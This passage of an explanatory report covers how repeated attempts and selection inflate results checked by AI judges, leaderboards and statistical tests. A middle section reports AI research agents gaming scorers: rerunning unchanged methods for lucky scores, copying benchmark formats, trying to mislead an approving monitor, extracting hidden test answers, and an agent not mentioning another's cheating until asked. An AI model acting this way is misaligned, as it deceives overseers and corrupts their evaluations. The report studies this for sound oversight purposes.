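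Hossain and colleagues also found that the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. A low correlation is not enough to make a small model a good second judge. The small models were right only 66% of the time, and they made so many mistakes that many were the same as the leading models' mistakes. The reported figures imply that a small model would repeat about 43% of a leading model's errors, against about 48% for another leading model. The user therefore needs the rate in the first column of the table.

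Other measurements found less overlap. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had AI judges decide whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. On average, the errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on the coding tasks, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, and the two err equally often, a second judge would repeat 28% to 34% of the first one's errors. The cap in the running example would then be about 30.

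Asking the same model again adds even less. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the papers with planted errors. The repeat runs found nothing new, whereas different systems found errors that the best one had missed.

Reviewers are more likely to differ if they have different evidence. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in recent astrophysics and machine-learning papers. In the astrophysics papers, a reviewing system that had to open the cited works caught 47% of the false citations, and no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of numerical errors by reading, and 91% when it could also run code. The advantage from opening cited works disappeared on the machine-learning papers, possibly because the models had already learned that literature.

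A human and an AI may also make a better pair of reviewers than two AIs. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), four AI models tried to recognise synthetic images. The correlation between any two models' results was 0.66 to 0.84, compared with only 0.26 to 0.34 between models and humans. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied changes to the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. Three AI reviewers together raised only 6.9% of the 1,912 concerns from human reviewers. A quarter of the human comments were about missing content, compared with only 5% of the AI comments.

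An AI may not be the better second reviewer, even though the company's reviewer is human. The flaw in the ninth draft is an unstated assumption, and AI reviewers have the most trouble noticing what is missing.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors who work with AI, recommends testing both on the same cases and recording when they fail together. It notes that breast lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI. Such an audit measures the right quantity, but it needs many cases when false passes are rare. In the running example, a user would need about 30,000 wrong answers to find 30 that the first reviewer would pass. If the second reviewer rejected all 30, the user could be 95% confident that the rate in the table was below about one in 10, which would justify a cap of about 100 attempts. A cap of 10,000 would require about three million wrong answers.

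### Planning attempts from a labelled pilot

Iyengar also built a planner, SPLIT, that chooses how many attempts to make, which models to use and how many judges to consult. It works in three steps:

1. The user collects a pilot, usually 8 to 64 answers to each of a set of questions, and labels each answer right or wrong.
2. SPLIT estimates how difficulty varies, how far the models fail on the same questions and how often the check errs, including how often judges are fooled together.
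3. It predicts the success rate of every plan within the budget and picks the best one.

Iyengar calibrated SPLIT on half of the questions in each collection and tested it on the other half. Each rule had to divide a budget between attempts and judges, and the table shows how many percentage points it fell short of the best plan in hindsight.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
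| SPLIT, assuming judges err independently | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Always one judge call | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine judge calls | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Across all the tests, a version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best plan, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. On SWE-bench Verified, when the agent had only one attempt, filtering its repairs through an AI judge lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and the agent could not try again. SPLIT therefore learned to use no judge for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two and a stricter one for four or more.

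SPLIT is better at ranking plans than at predicting their success. In one test on MATH, its largest forecast error averaged 11 points, but the plans it chose were within about half a point of the best. The pilot also has to resemble the questions and models the user will have later. When Iyengar used small pilots of the oldest SWE-bench systems, all the forecasting methods badly underestimated the newer ones. SPLIT doesn't model near-identical answers, which could matter most when there are many attempts.

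SPLIT's more important limitation for a retry cap is that it maximises the share of questions with a correct accepted answer, so a wrong accepted answer counts the same as no answer. Under that goal, further attempts never make the result worse, and the only reason to stop is cost. But the company would much rather have no safety argument than a false one. It could still use a pilot to estimate the false-pass rate for questions of the same kind, and then apply the δ/f rule. However, somebody would first have to label the pilot's safety arguments correctly, and the company's own reviewer would have mislabelled the ninth draft as sound.

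## Observation: AI researchers that rerun and select

AI agents that do research often send their work to an automatic scorer hundreds of times, and their logs record what they tried and why. This makes their selection easier to observe than the reviewer's. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, that looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models.

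### How the agents searched

Each team worked on one known failure, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). It had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced the failure in a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each researcher agent then repeated these steps:

1. The agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of the team's results, searches the web and ranks a few candidate methods.
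2. It describes its top choice in a short paper that contains no results.
3. An AI monitor checks the code against the paper and the rules, which forbid training on benchmark data, for example.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and tests its general abilities.
6. The agent posts the result and the code to a forum that the whole team can read, then starts a fresh session, keeping only a file of notes.

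The score on each benchmark is how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes. A method that raises a model from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. The leaderboard ranks methods by the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. The agents never see the test questions, but after each submission they see their score on every benchmark.

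### Rerunning an unchanged model

The teams proposed 1,601 methods. A second monitor later read the agents' logs, including their reasoning, and flagged 39 of the methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approves methods. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

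A rerun can score higher by luck because the model's answers are partly random and AI judges grade some of the benchmarks. If the scores of equally good runs follow a normal distribution, about 6.7% of runs score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that none of ten runs does is 0.933^10, or about 50%, so the best of ten beats the mean by more than 1.5 standard deviations about half the time. On average it beats the mean by 1.54 standard deviations, the same as the best of ten equally good drafts.

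| Equally good runs | Average gain from keeping the highest score, in standard deviations | Gain if the standard deviation is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 150 | 2.65 | 5.3 points |

The 2 points are invented, but even a little luck can matter on this leaderboard. On one hallucination benchmark, the untrained model scored 57.7%, leaving a gap of 42.3 points to 100%. A lucky gain of 3.1 points would count as closing 7% of that gap.

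Rerunning a method is good practice if the researcher averages the results. The average of ten runs has no upward bias, and its standard deviation is 0.32 times that of a single run. A leaderboard that ranks every submission by its own score gives researchers an incentive to rerun a method until they get a lucky score. Ranking each method by its average over all its runs would remove that incentive.

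The reruns did little visible harm in this study. Only one of the 39 flagged methods reached a top-three place. It was a lucky rerun of a method that was already effective, and Chen and colleagues did not choose it as their final method. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor detected. The monitor used Claude models, as the agents did, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

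### The best of about 150

Luck also affects the choice when every agent follows the rules. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' best method for each failure with the best idea from human researchers. The 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after a test. The agents' best method scored higher on all seven. But Chen and colleagues caution that this method is the best of roughly 150, so its score is biased upward because it is the maximum of noisy results.

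If all 150 methods were equally good, the winner's score would overstate its quality by 2.65 standard deviations of luck on average. Real differences between methods reduce this bias. If quality and luck both follow normal distributions and vary equally, the bias is 1.9 standard deviations of luck. If quality varies five times as much as luck, the bias falls to 0.5 standard deviations of luck. The human result has a smaller bias of the same kind, because it is the best of about four ideas per failure.

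If the 150 methods were independent attempts from one base policy, choosing among them would add at most log₂(150), or about 7.2, bits of selection. But the agents read one another's scores and built on one another's code. Under the earlier rule for retries with feedback, one bit of information from each result would raise the worst-case limit to about 150 bits. The worst case is unlikely because much of what the agents learned was presumably about training methods, not weaknesses in the benchmarks. Still, the true figure can't be calculated from the number of methods.

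An experiment on sycophancy suggests that the shared results affected the search. Over the first 150 methods, a team with the forum closed 23.3% of the gap, and a team without it closed 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up varied by more than the difference between these two teams.

### What each safeguard exposes

The system freezes each agent's short paper before training and later publishes the same text with the result, so an agent can't see which method won and invent an explanation afterward. Freezing exposes changes to the explanation, but it doesn't stop anyone from choosing the best of 150 frozen papers.

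A held-out benchmark, which the agents never see, exposes methods that won by luck or by exploiting something specific to the other benchmarks, because luck on one set of questions doesn't carry over to another. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no effect, the chance of this would be about one in 1,024. This is good evidence that the improvements were real, but it doesn't show that they were as large as the leaderboard suggested.

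The researchers then took the top three methods for each failure and chose the one with the highest held-out score. This choice adds at most 1.6 bits of selection, and if the three were equally good, the winner's held-out score would be 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. They needed another test that they had not used in any choice.

For this they used Petri, an auditing tool. One AI invents scenarios and talks to the trained model, then an AI judge rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The audit can expose selection on the leaderboard and on the held-out benchmark, unless it misses the same problems they do. The chosen methods made the models safer than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

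For two failures, deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower on the leaderboard. In prompt injection, a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. Lower ratings are safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Better than a tenth of methods | 7.0 | 5.6 |
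| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winner did no better than a method near the middle, so the later gains in score brought no measurable gain in safety. The benchmarks may have stopped rewarding real improvements, or the small models may have been about as safe as they could get. The paper adds that four methods for each of two failures are too few to rule out a slow, continuing improvement.

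The need for several benchmarks was clearer. One team worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. Its winning method closed 2.0% of the gap on one unseen benchmark and worsened results on another. Rerunning the method on the first benchmark would not have exposed this, because its success there may have been repeatable.

The chosen methods also came close to failing the checks. A method fails the test of general abilities only if a score falls by more than about 11 to 13 points, since smaller drops could be noise. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Although any one of these drops could be due to chance, it is unlikely that all ten were.

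In a separate week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the winner barely passed a check for refusing too many harmless requests, and every submission with a higher score failed it. Selecting for high scores would produce this pattern if refusing more requests is an easy way to look safe. A winner that barely passes a check is worth testing again on new data.

### Unlimited submissions and noisy scores

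In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, and allowed them unlimited submissions. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, whereas two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods.

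The agents also found ways to exploit the scorer. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, the numbers that set the randomness in a training run. It repeatedly kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Picking the best of ten seeds in each of three generations would amount to about 10 bits, the same as choosing each of the safety argument's three chapters from ten drafts.

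Agents also worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Each question had only two possible answers, so a single comparison could reveal the correct one. This is much more efficient than blind guessing, and it would appear in a submission log as one or two attempts.

Wen and colleagues report that limiting submissions prevented these tricks only when the limit was very strict, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. This is direct evidence against relying on a retry cap alone when the scorer returns detailed feedback. The researchers recommend testing the winning ideas on entirely new datasets.

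Their best idea passed that test on mathematics and programming. Another leading idea improved a production model's result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspected that their implementation was at fault, so the small gain does not show that the idea's original score was luck.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the quality of the score can matter more than the number of attempts. The researchers ran agents on 30 past machine-learning competitions and compared their results with those of human competitors. In one version, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. In the other, an external evaluator scored every solution on the same hidden data, and the final choice used a second hidden set.

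| Evaluation | Average percentile among human entries after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed hidden data | 71.8 | 76.0 |

An agent that chooses its own validation data may get an easy set by chance, which makes a mediocre solution look like the best one. When the data was fixed, every solution was scored on the same questions, and the extra two days of attempts continued to help.

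Making the final choice on the data used in the search worked almost as well as using the second set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorisation of the data, caused the problem, though they warn that longer searches could still overfit. The external evaluator also prevented other errors, such as bugs that produced perfect scores, so lucky data may explain only part of the difference.

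### When a reviewer picks the winner

Much research has no benchmark, so an AI reviewer has to compare the runs instead. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's report on misbehaving AI agents, describes asking one agent to merge the work of several others trying to raise the same score. One of them had blatantly cheated, so its approach appeared to perform much better. The merging agent did not mention the cheating until Greenblatt asked, though it then confirmed it immediately. By then he had wasted time tuning the merged version.

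Greenblatt also had the impression that cheating was more common when more computation went into a task, for example through best-of-N. Selection alone could cause this. If 5% of runs cheat and a cheating run always looks best, picking the best of ten runs will select a cheating run about 40% of the time, even though each run is no more likely to cheat than before.

Reviewers also seemed to be worse at judging projects that had already used regular AI reviews to decide what to work on. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that work adapted to one review process can also get past a somewhat different one. Greenblatt gives no counts or comparison group for either impression.

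### Testing the choice directly

Case reports like these can show that agents select lucky or misleading results, but not how much this harms the final research. In the study of alignment failures, the agents learned as they made more attempts, so the effect of extra attempts can't be separated from the effect of learning. Measuring the harm from reruns would require comparing otherwise identical teams with and without reruns, and testing both teams' winning results on fresh data. The 2.4% rate also can't be applied to other agents, which may have different incentives and a different monitor.

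In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran a controlled test of how two AI systems choose which result to report. The systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, carry out research projects and write papers about them. Good practice is to choose a method using training and validation data and to use the test data only once, at the end.

The researchers took five attempts from each of 20 projects. In the original records, the attempts with the best training and validation scores also had the best test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices in both cases.

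| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

The test scores influenced both systems' choices, and The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst attempt almost half the time. Choosing among five attempts adds at most 2.3 bits of selection. If the five were equally good and the system picked the one with the highest test score, the paper would overstate the result by 1.16 standard deviations on average. The altered scores show what the systems respond to, but not how much their ordinary papers overstate results.

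A reader would have trouble noticing this selection in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked an AI auditor to judge whether each of 200 projects contained it, and half did. The auditor was right 53.5% of the time when given only the paper, little better than guessing, and 70% of the time when also given the logs and code.

With the full record, the auditor found 67% of the cases of this selection, compared with 32% from the paper alone, but it still wrongly flagged 27% of the projects without it. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any research that an AI system has carried out. A regulator who receives only the company's ninth draft has even less information than the auditor who saw only the paper, because that auditor also had the task description and detection rules.

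## Records: when many people search and one result is kept

A log of attempts usually covers one person or one team. If many people are trying to answer the same question, each can stay under a strict retry cap while the group makes thousands of attempts. How much this matters depends on what the group does with the results.

### One shared answer or many separate ones

Suppose 1,000 people each use the same AI to generate 8 drafts on the same subject and keep the one that an AI judge scores highest. If their organisation then adopts the highest-scoring of the 1,000 kept drafts, it has chosen among 8,000 attempts. That is 13 bits of selection, although each person's log records only 3. If all the drafts are equally good and the judge's errors are normally distributed, the adopted draft's score is about 3.8 standard deviations too high on average, compared with 1.4 for the best of eight.

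If each person uses their own draft instead, selection stays at 3 bits per person. More people will have a bad draft than if only one person had asked, but only because more drafts are in use. Selection also stays at 3 bits if the organisation decides in advance whose draft it will adopt, because the other 999 scores don't affect which draft is used.

In the running example, the check accepts one wrong answer in 1,000. Suppose 100 people make up to ten attempts each at a question the AI can't answer. Each person has a 1% chance of accepting a wrong answer, and the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%.

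| | Each person uses their own answer | Everyone uses the first answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Most attempts behind an answer | 10 | 1,000 |
| Limit on selection | 3.3 bits | 10 bits |
| Chance that a given person ends up with a wrong answer | 1% | 63% |
| Average number of people with a wrong answer | 1 | 63 |

Sharing makes the outcome much worse here because it adds to the selection and then copies the result to everyone. To bring the risk back to 1%, the 100 people would have to limit themselves to ten attempts in total, or find a check that accepts only one in 100,000 wrong answers.

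These figures assume independent attempts. If the AI gives everyone the same wrong answer and the check is consistent, the chance of any false pass is only 0.1%. But when one occurs, all 100 people have the wrong answer, even if they never shared anything.

### Several teams testing one claim

Scientists faced this problem long before AI. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out how far readers should trust a positive result when several teams test the same claim independently. Let R be the odds that the claim is true before anyone tests it, α the significance threshold, and β the chance that a team misses a real effect. If at least one of n teams reports a positive result, the chance that the claim is true is:

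R(1 − β^n) / [R(1 − β^n) + 1 − (1 − α)^n]

The term 1 − β^n is the chance that at least one team detects a real effect, and 1 − (1 − α)^n is the chance that at least one gets a positive result when there is no effect. The threshold α corresponds to the false-pass rate.

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 10, each team has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its *power*), and the threshold is 5%.

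| Teams | Chance of a positive result if the claim is true | Chance of a positive result if it is false | Chance that a claim with a positive result is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 62% |
| 2 | 96% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 23% | 31% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 40% | 20% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 92% | 10% |

The claim had a 9% chance of being true before any tests. When 50 teams test it, learning that one of them got a positive result is almost no evidence that it is true.

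The formula applies to readers who hear only that some team got a positive result, and who would therefore give the claim a 20% chance. Readers who also knew that the other nine teams had found nothing could dismiss the claim almost entirely. If the claim were true, about eight of the ten teams should get a positive result, and the chance that only one would is about one in 240,000.

A further test also helps, provided somebody commits to reporting it whatever the result. With these figures, a positive replication multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.05, or 16, which raises the chance from 20% to 80%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) made the general case in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. They cite a survey of links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

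Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique of Ioannidis's paper, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but objected that his model greatly understates the evidence a study can provide. His formula counts every result below the threshold equally, so a p-value of 0.04 has the same weight as one of 0.00001. Ten teams could easily get 0.04 by chance but would almost never get 0.00001.

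### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score on a public leaderboard. Companies can test unreleased models there under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. A company could test many variants and publish only the best one's score. Choosing the best of 27 variants adds up to 4.8 bits of selection that readers of the leaderboard could not see.

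To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model that did similarly well on internal tests scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper also simulated the gain from choosing the best variant, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

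LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depended entirely on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to zero as new users voted. It also noted that the error margins of the two identical copies overlapped, and that every company was allowed to test variants.

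Much of the disagreement is about the number of votes. The identical copies had error margins of about ±20 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which would take roughly four times as many votes as the copies had.

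New votes remove the luck but not the selection for whatever voters like. If one variant wins because of its cheerful tone, later voters will probably prefer it too. LMArena regards helping companies find their best models as a benefit of testing, which is fair if readers want the same things as voters. Singh and colleagues found some evidence that readers may want different things. Training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and does not represent the live leaderboard.

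Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the score of every variant and setting a public limit, such as three variants per company at a time. The limit alone would still leave a lot of selection, because three variants from each of the 42 model providers they studied would make 126 attempts at the top position, or about 7 bits.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since April 2026, still lets companies test several variants and receive the results privately. If a company releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy does not require anyone to publish how many variants a company tried.

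### Correcting for the attempts everyone can see

Even without private variants, luck tends to inflate a leaderboard's top score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this bias for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software faults, with 173 systems on the board. Their method works in four steps:

1. Draw 268 of the tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the systems on them.
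2. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the random draw.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Scale the average down, because scores on 500 tasks contain less luck than scores on 268.

The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the method estimated the bias at 0.9 points. That is much less than the nearly 5 points that luck would add if all 173 systems were equally good and their results independent, but it is more than seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025. Xu and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the leaders from the other systems in a top group of 13.

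The method was tested on 14 benchmarks by choosing the winner on half of the tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. A leaderboard's host could publish such a correction without asking anyone for more information, but it covers only the systems on the board.

### Many researchers, one dataset

Researchers who reuse public data can produce the same bias without competing. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. One researcher runs two tests on a dataset and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. To correct for running two tests, the researcher halves the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025 and reports one finding. If two researchers had each run one of the tests, neither would have made a correction, and they would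 have reported two findings from the same data.

Thompson and colleagues argue that the correction does not depend on who runs a test or when. Otherwise, a researcher could avoid it by giving each test to a different person or by waiting between tests.

They then measured the effect on brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, a widely shared dataset. They ran 12,376 tests to see whether any of 182 behavioural measures was related to the thickness of any of 68 brain regions. Correcting for all the tests together left two findings. When they treated each behavioural measure as a separate study that corrected only for its own 68 tests, they got 30 or 44 findings, depending on the correction. They did not know which relationships were real, but thought most of the extra findings were probably false. The separate studies were simulated, so these figures show what careless reuse could produce,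 not what researchers have published.

### Why Kaggle competitions mostly escaped

The best counter-evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Participants submit predictions as often as the rules allow and see their scores on part of the test data. Their scores on the rest stay private until the end and decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little sign that participants had adapted to the public part. Even among the top submissions, the gap in accuracy was typically less than 1 percentage point.

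The size of the test data makes this less surprising. The standard deviation of an accuracy score is at most 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of test examples. The earlier limit on the winner's average error, σ√(2 ln N), then gives the following figures for submissions that don't respond to feedback.

| Examples in the public test | Most the best score can be inflated on average, 1,000 submissions | 35,000 submissions |
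|---|---|---|
| 90 | 19.6 points | 24.1 points |
| 1,000 | 5.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 250,000 | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |

The largest accuracy competition had about 35,000 submissions and 250,000 public examples. Picking the best of 35,000 submissions is about 15 bits of selection, which could inflate the top score by at most half a percentage point. One of the few competitions with a large gap between public and private scores had only 90 public examples. Others had very small test sets, or public and private data of different kinds. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

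Participants responded to feedback, so in theory the inflation could have been much worse. Most evidently used their scores to find better methods rather than to work out the hidden answers. AI agents can do the same. When Bertran and colleagues let agents see full scores for up to several hundred rounds, performance on unseen data kept pace with those scores on all eight datasets. The researchers think this is because successful strategies are simple enough to fit into the short summaries described earlier, which have little room for details of a particular test set. For one method with about 30 non-standard choices, a 16-token summary was enough.

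Smaller searches are less reliably safe. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) studied automated searches for the best training settings. In about 40% of the runs, the search ended with settings that did worse on new data than ones it had already tried, though usually only slightly worse.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes machine learning more reliable. Their evidence supports their doubt for large tests with known right answers, where the only error in the score comes from which examples the test happens to contain, and adding examples reduces that error. Reading more drafts would not help the company's reviewer, who would overlook the shared assumption in every one.

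### Shared error budgets

Statisticians have designed budgets that many people can share. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (Aharoni and Rosset, 2013) describes the simplest, *alpha-spending*. A group starts with a pool equal to the risk it will accept, such as 5%. Each test uses up an amount equal to its significance threshold, and testing stops when the pool is empty. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most 5%, no matter who ran the tests. The δ/f rule for retries works the same way. In the running example, the pool covers ten attempts, whether one person makes them all or ten people make one each.

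*Alpha-investing* refills the pool after a positive result. With the usual settings for a 5% limit, the pool starts at 4.75%. A test at a 1% threshold takes slightly more than 1 percentage point from the pool if it finds nothing, and a positive result adds 5 points. After three tests that find nothing and one positive result, the pool stands at 6.7%. In return, the guarantee is weaker, because it limits roughly the share of positive results that are false instead of the chance of any false positive. That suits a laboratory asking thousands of questions better than a company filing one safety argument. The guarantee also requires each test's error rate to stay within its threshold whatever happened in earlier tests, and this may fail if the reviewer has a fixed blind spot.

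Thompson and colleagues propose a third rule, *alpha-debt*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests so far, so it is 5% for the first test, 2.5% for the second and 1.7% for the third. Nobody has to revise earlier results, but the total risk grows with the harmonic number. After 100 tests, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 26%. Without correction, it would be over 99% if the tests were independent.

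They compared the rules on the brain data, with the 182 simulated studies in random order.

| Rule | Average number of findings |
|---|---|
| No correction between studies | 44 |
| Alpha-debt | 2.8 |
| Alpha-investing | 0.5 |
| Alpha-spending | 0.3 |
| All tests corrected together | 2 |

Alpha-spending and alpha-investing did so badly because Thompson and colleagues let each study use half of the remaining pool, which left almost nothing for later ones. Using up the pool more slowly would be fairer, but any fixed pool favors the earliest studies.

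Aharoni and Rosset's *quality preserving database* deals with this by charging researchers for each test, in new data or in money to collect more. Researchers describe the test to the database's manager, who sets its threshold and the charge. In the paper's example, researcher A needs 857 samples for a test at a 5% threshold. Researcher B has already used 0.1 percentage points of the shared 5% pool, so A must use a 4.9% threshold, which would make the test less likely to detect a real effect. The manager therefore charges B six samples, and with 863 samples A's test is as powerful as before. Each test gets only a fraction of what remains in the pool, so the pool never runs out, and the growing dataset makes up for the stricter thresholds.

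A group sharing a suite of software tests could similarly add tests as its members make more attempts. In the earlier example, 688 randomly chosen tests allowed ten attempts at a 1% risk, for programs that fail on at least 1% of inputs. Each doubling of the attempts requires 69 more tests, so the 100 people with ten attempts each could share one program at the same risk if the suite grew to 1,146 tests. The new tests must be of the same kind as the old ones. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) calls the corresponding assumption for its database, that new samples match the old ones in quality and distribution, a critical limitation.

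### Who would keep the tally

The host of a check is in the best position to count attempts, because every result has to come from the host. Arena already knows how many variants each company has tested. A data repository that runs analyses for researchers could count them too, but one that lets people download the data can't count the analyses they run themselves. Thompson and colleagues therefore conclude that strict budgets conflict with open access. They suggest that repositories at least record all known uses of a dataset.

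Competing laboratories that use their own private checks have no common host. A regulator could require them to register each attempt before learning its result, so that nobody can leave out the failures afterward. Arena applies a similar rule to publicly released models. Once testing starts, a company can't stop it, and Arena publishes the score. Thompson and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers register their analyses of a new dataset after reading a description of it but before its release.

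Whoever keeps the register also has to decide which attempts to count together. Thompson and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, grouping tests that a researcher would have corrected for together if she had run them all at once. By that standard, four colleagues asking for the same safety argument share one count. Two companies writing about different models would normally have separate counts, unless a regulator planned to adopt the better argument as a template for the industry.

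A common tally is hardly practical for private users. An AI provider sees its own customers' requests, but it would have to read private conversations to find out which customers asked the same question, and it still wouldn't know which answers they kept. Users can also switch providers. Most of them use only their own answers, so a personal cap is enough. It is not enough when one answer spreads widely, because the person who shares it can report their own attempts but not those of everyone whose answers attracted no attention.

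### Attempts nobody reports

Missing records do more damage under some correction rules than others. Thompson and colleagues warn that if laboratories report only their successes, an alpha-investing pool keeps growing and the thresholds become more lenient. Alpha-debt needs only the number of tests, and correcting with an underestimate of that number is better than not correcting at all.

Another approach is to calculate how many hidden attempts a result could withstand. Yang and Chen (2026) do this for one model's lead over another in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* A lead normally has to exceed 1.64 standard errors to count as statistically significant. If the company secretly chose among 27 variants, a lead of 2.9 standard errors is always enough. The exact requirement is lower when the variants tend to get the same questions right, because similar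 variants provide fewer independent chances for a lucky score. Yang and Chen found that 27 variants could require the same lead as anywhere from 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the 27 are.

They applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models. In 391 of the pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not significant even if nobody had hidden any variants. One of the other three leads would no longer be significant if the company had tried just three variants. The calculation can't determine how many variants a company tried, and it doesn't cover variants that the company adjusted in response to benchmark scores.

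The same reasoning works for the δ/f rule. If a check accepts one wrong answer in a million and the tolerated risk is 1%, a passing answer is acceptable as long as the whole group made at most 10,000 attempts. A user who can't find out how many attempts were made can often judge whether there could have been more than 10,000.

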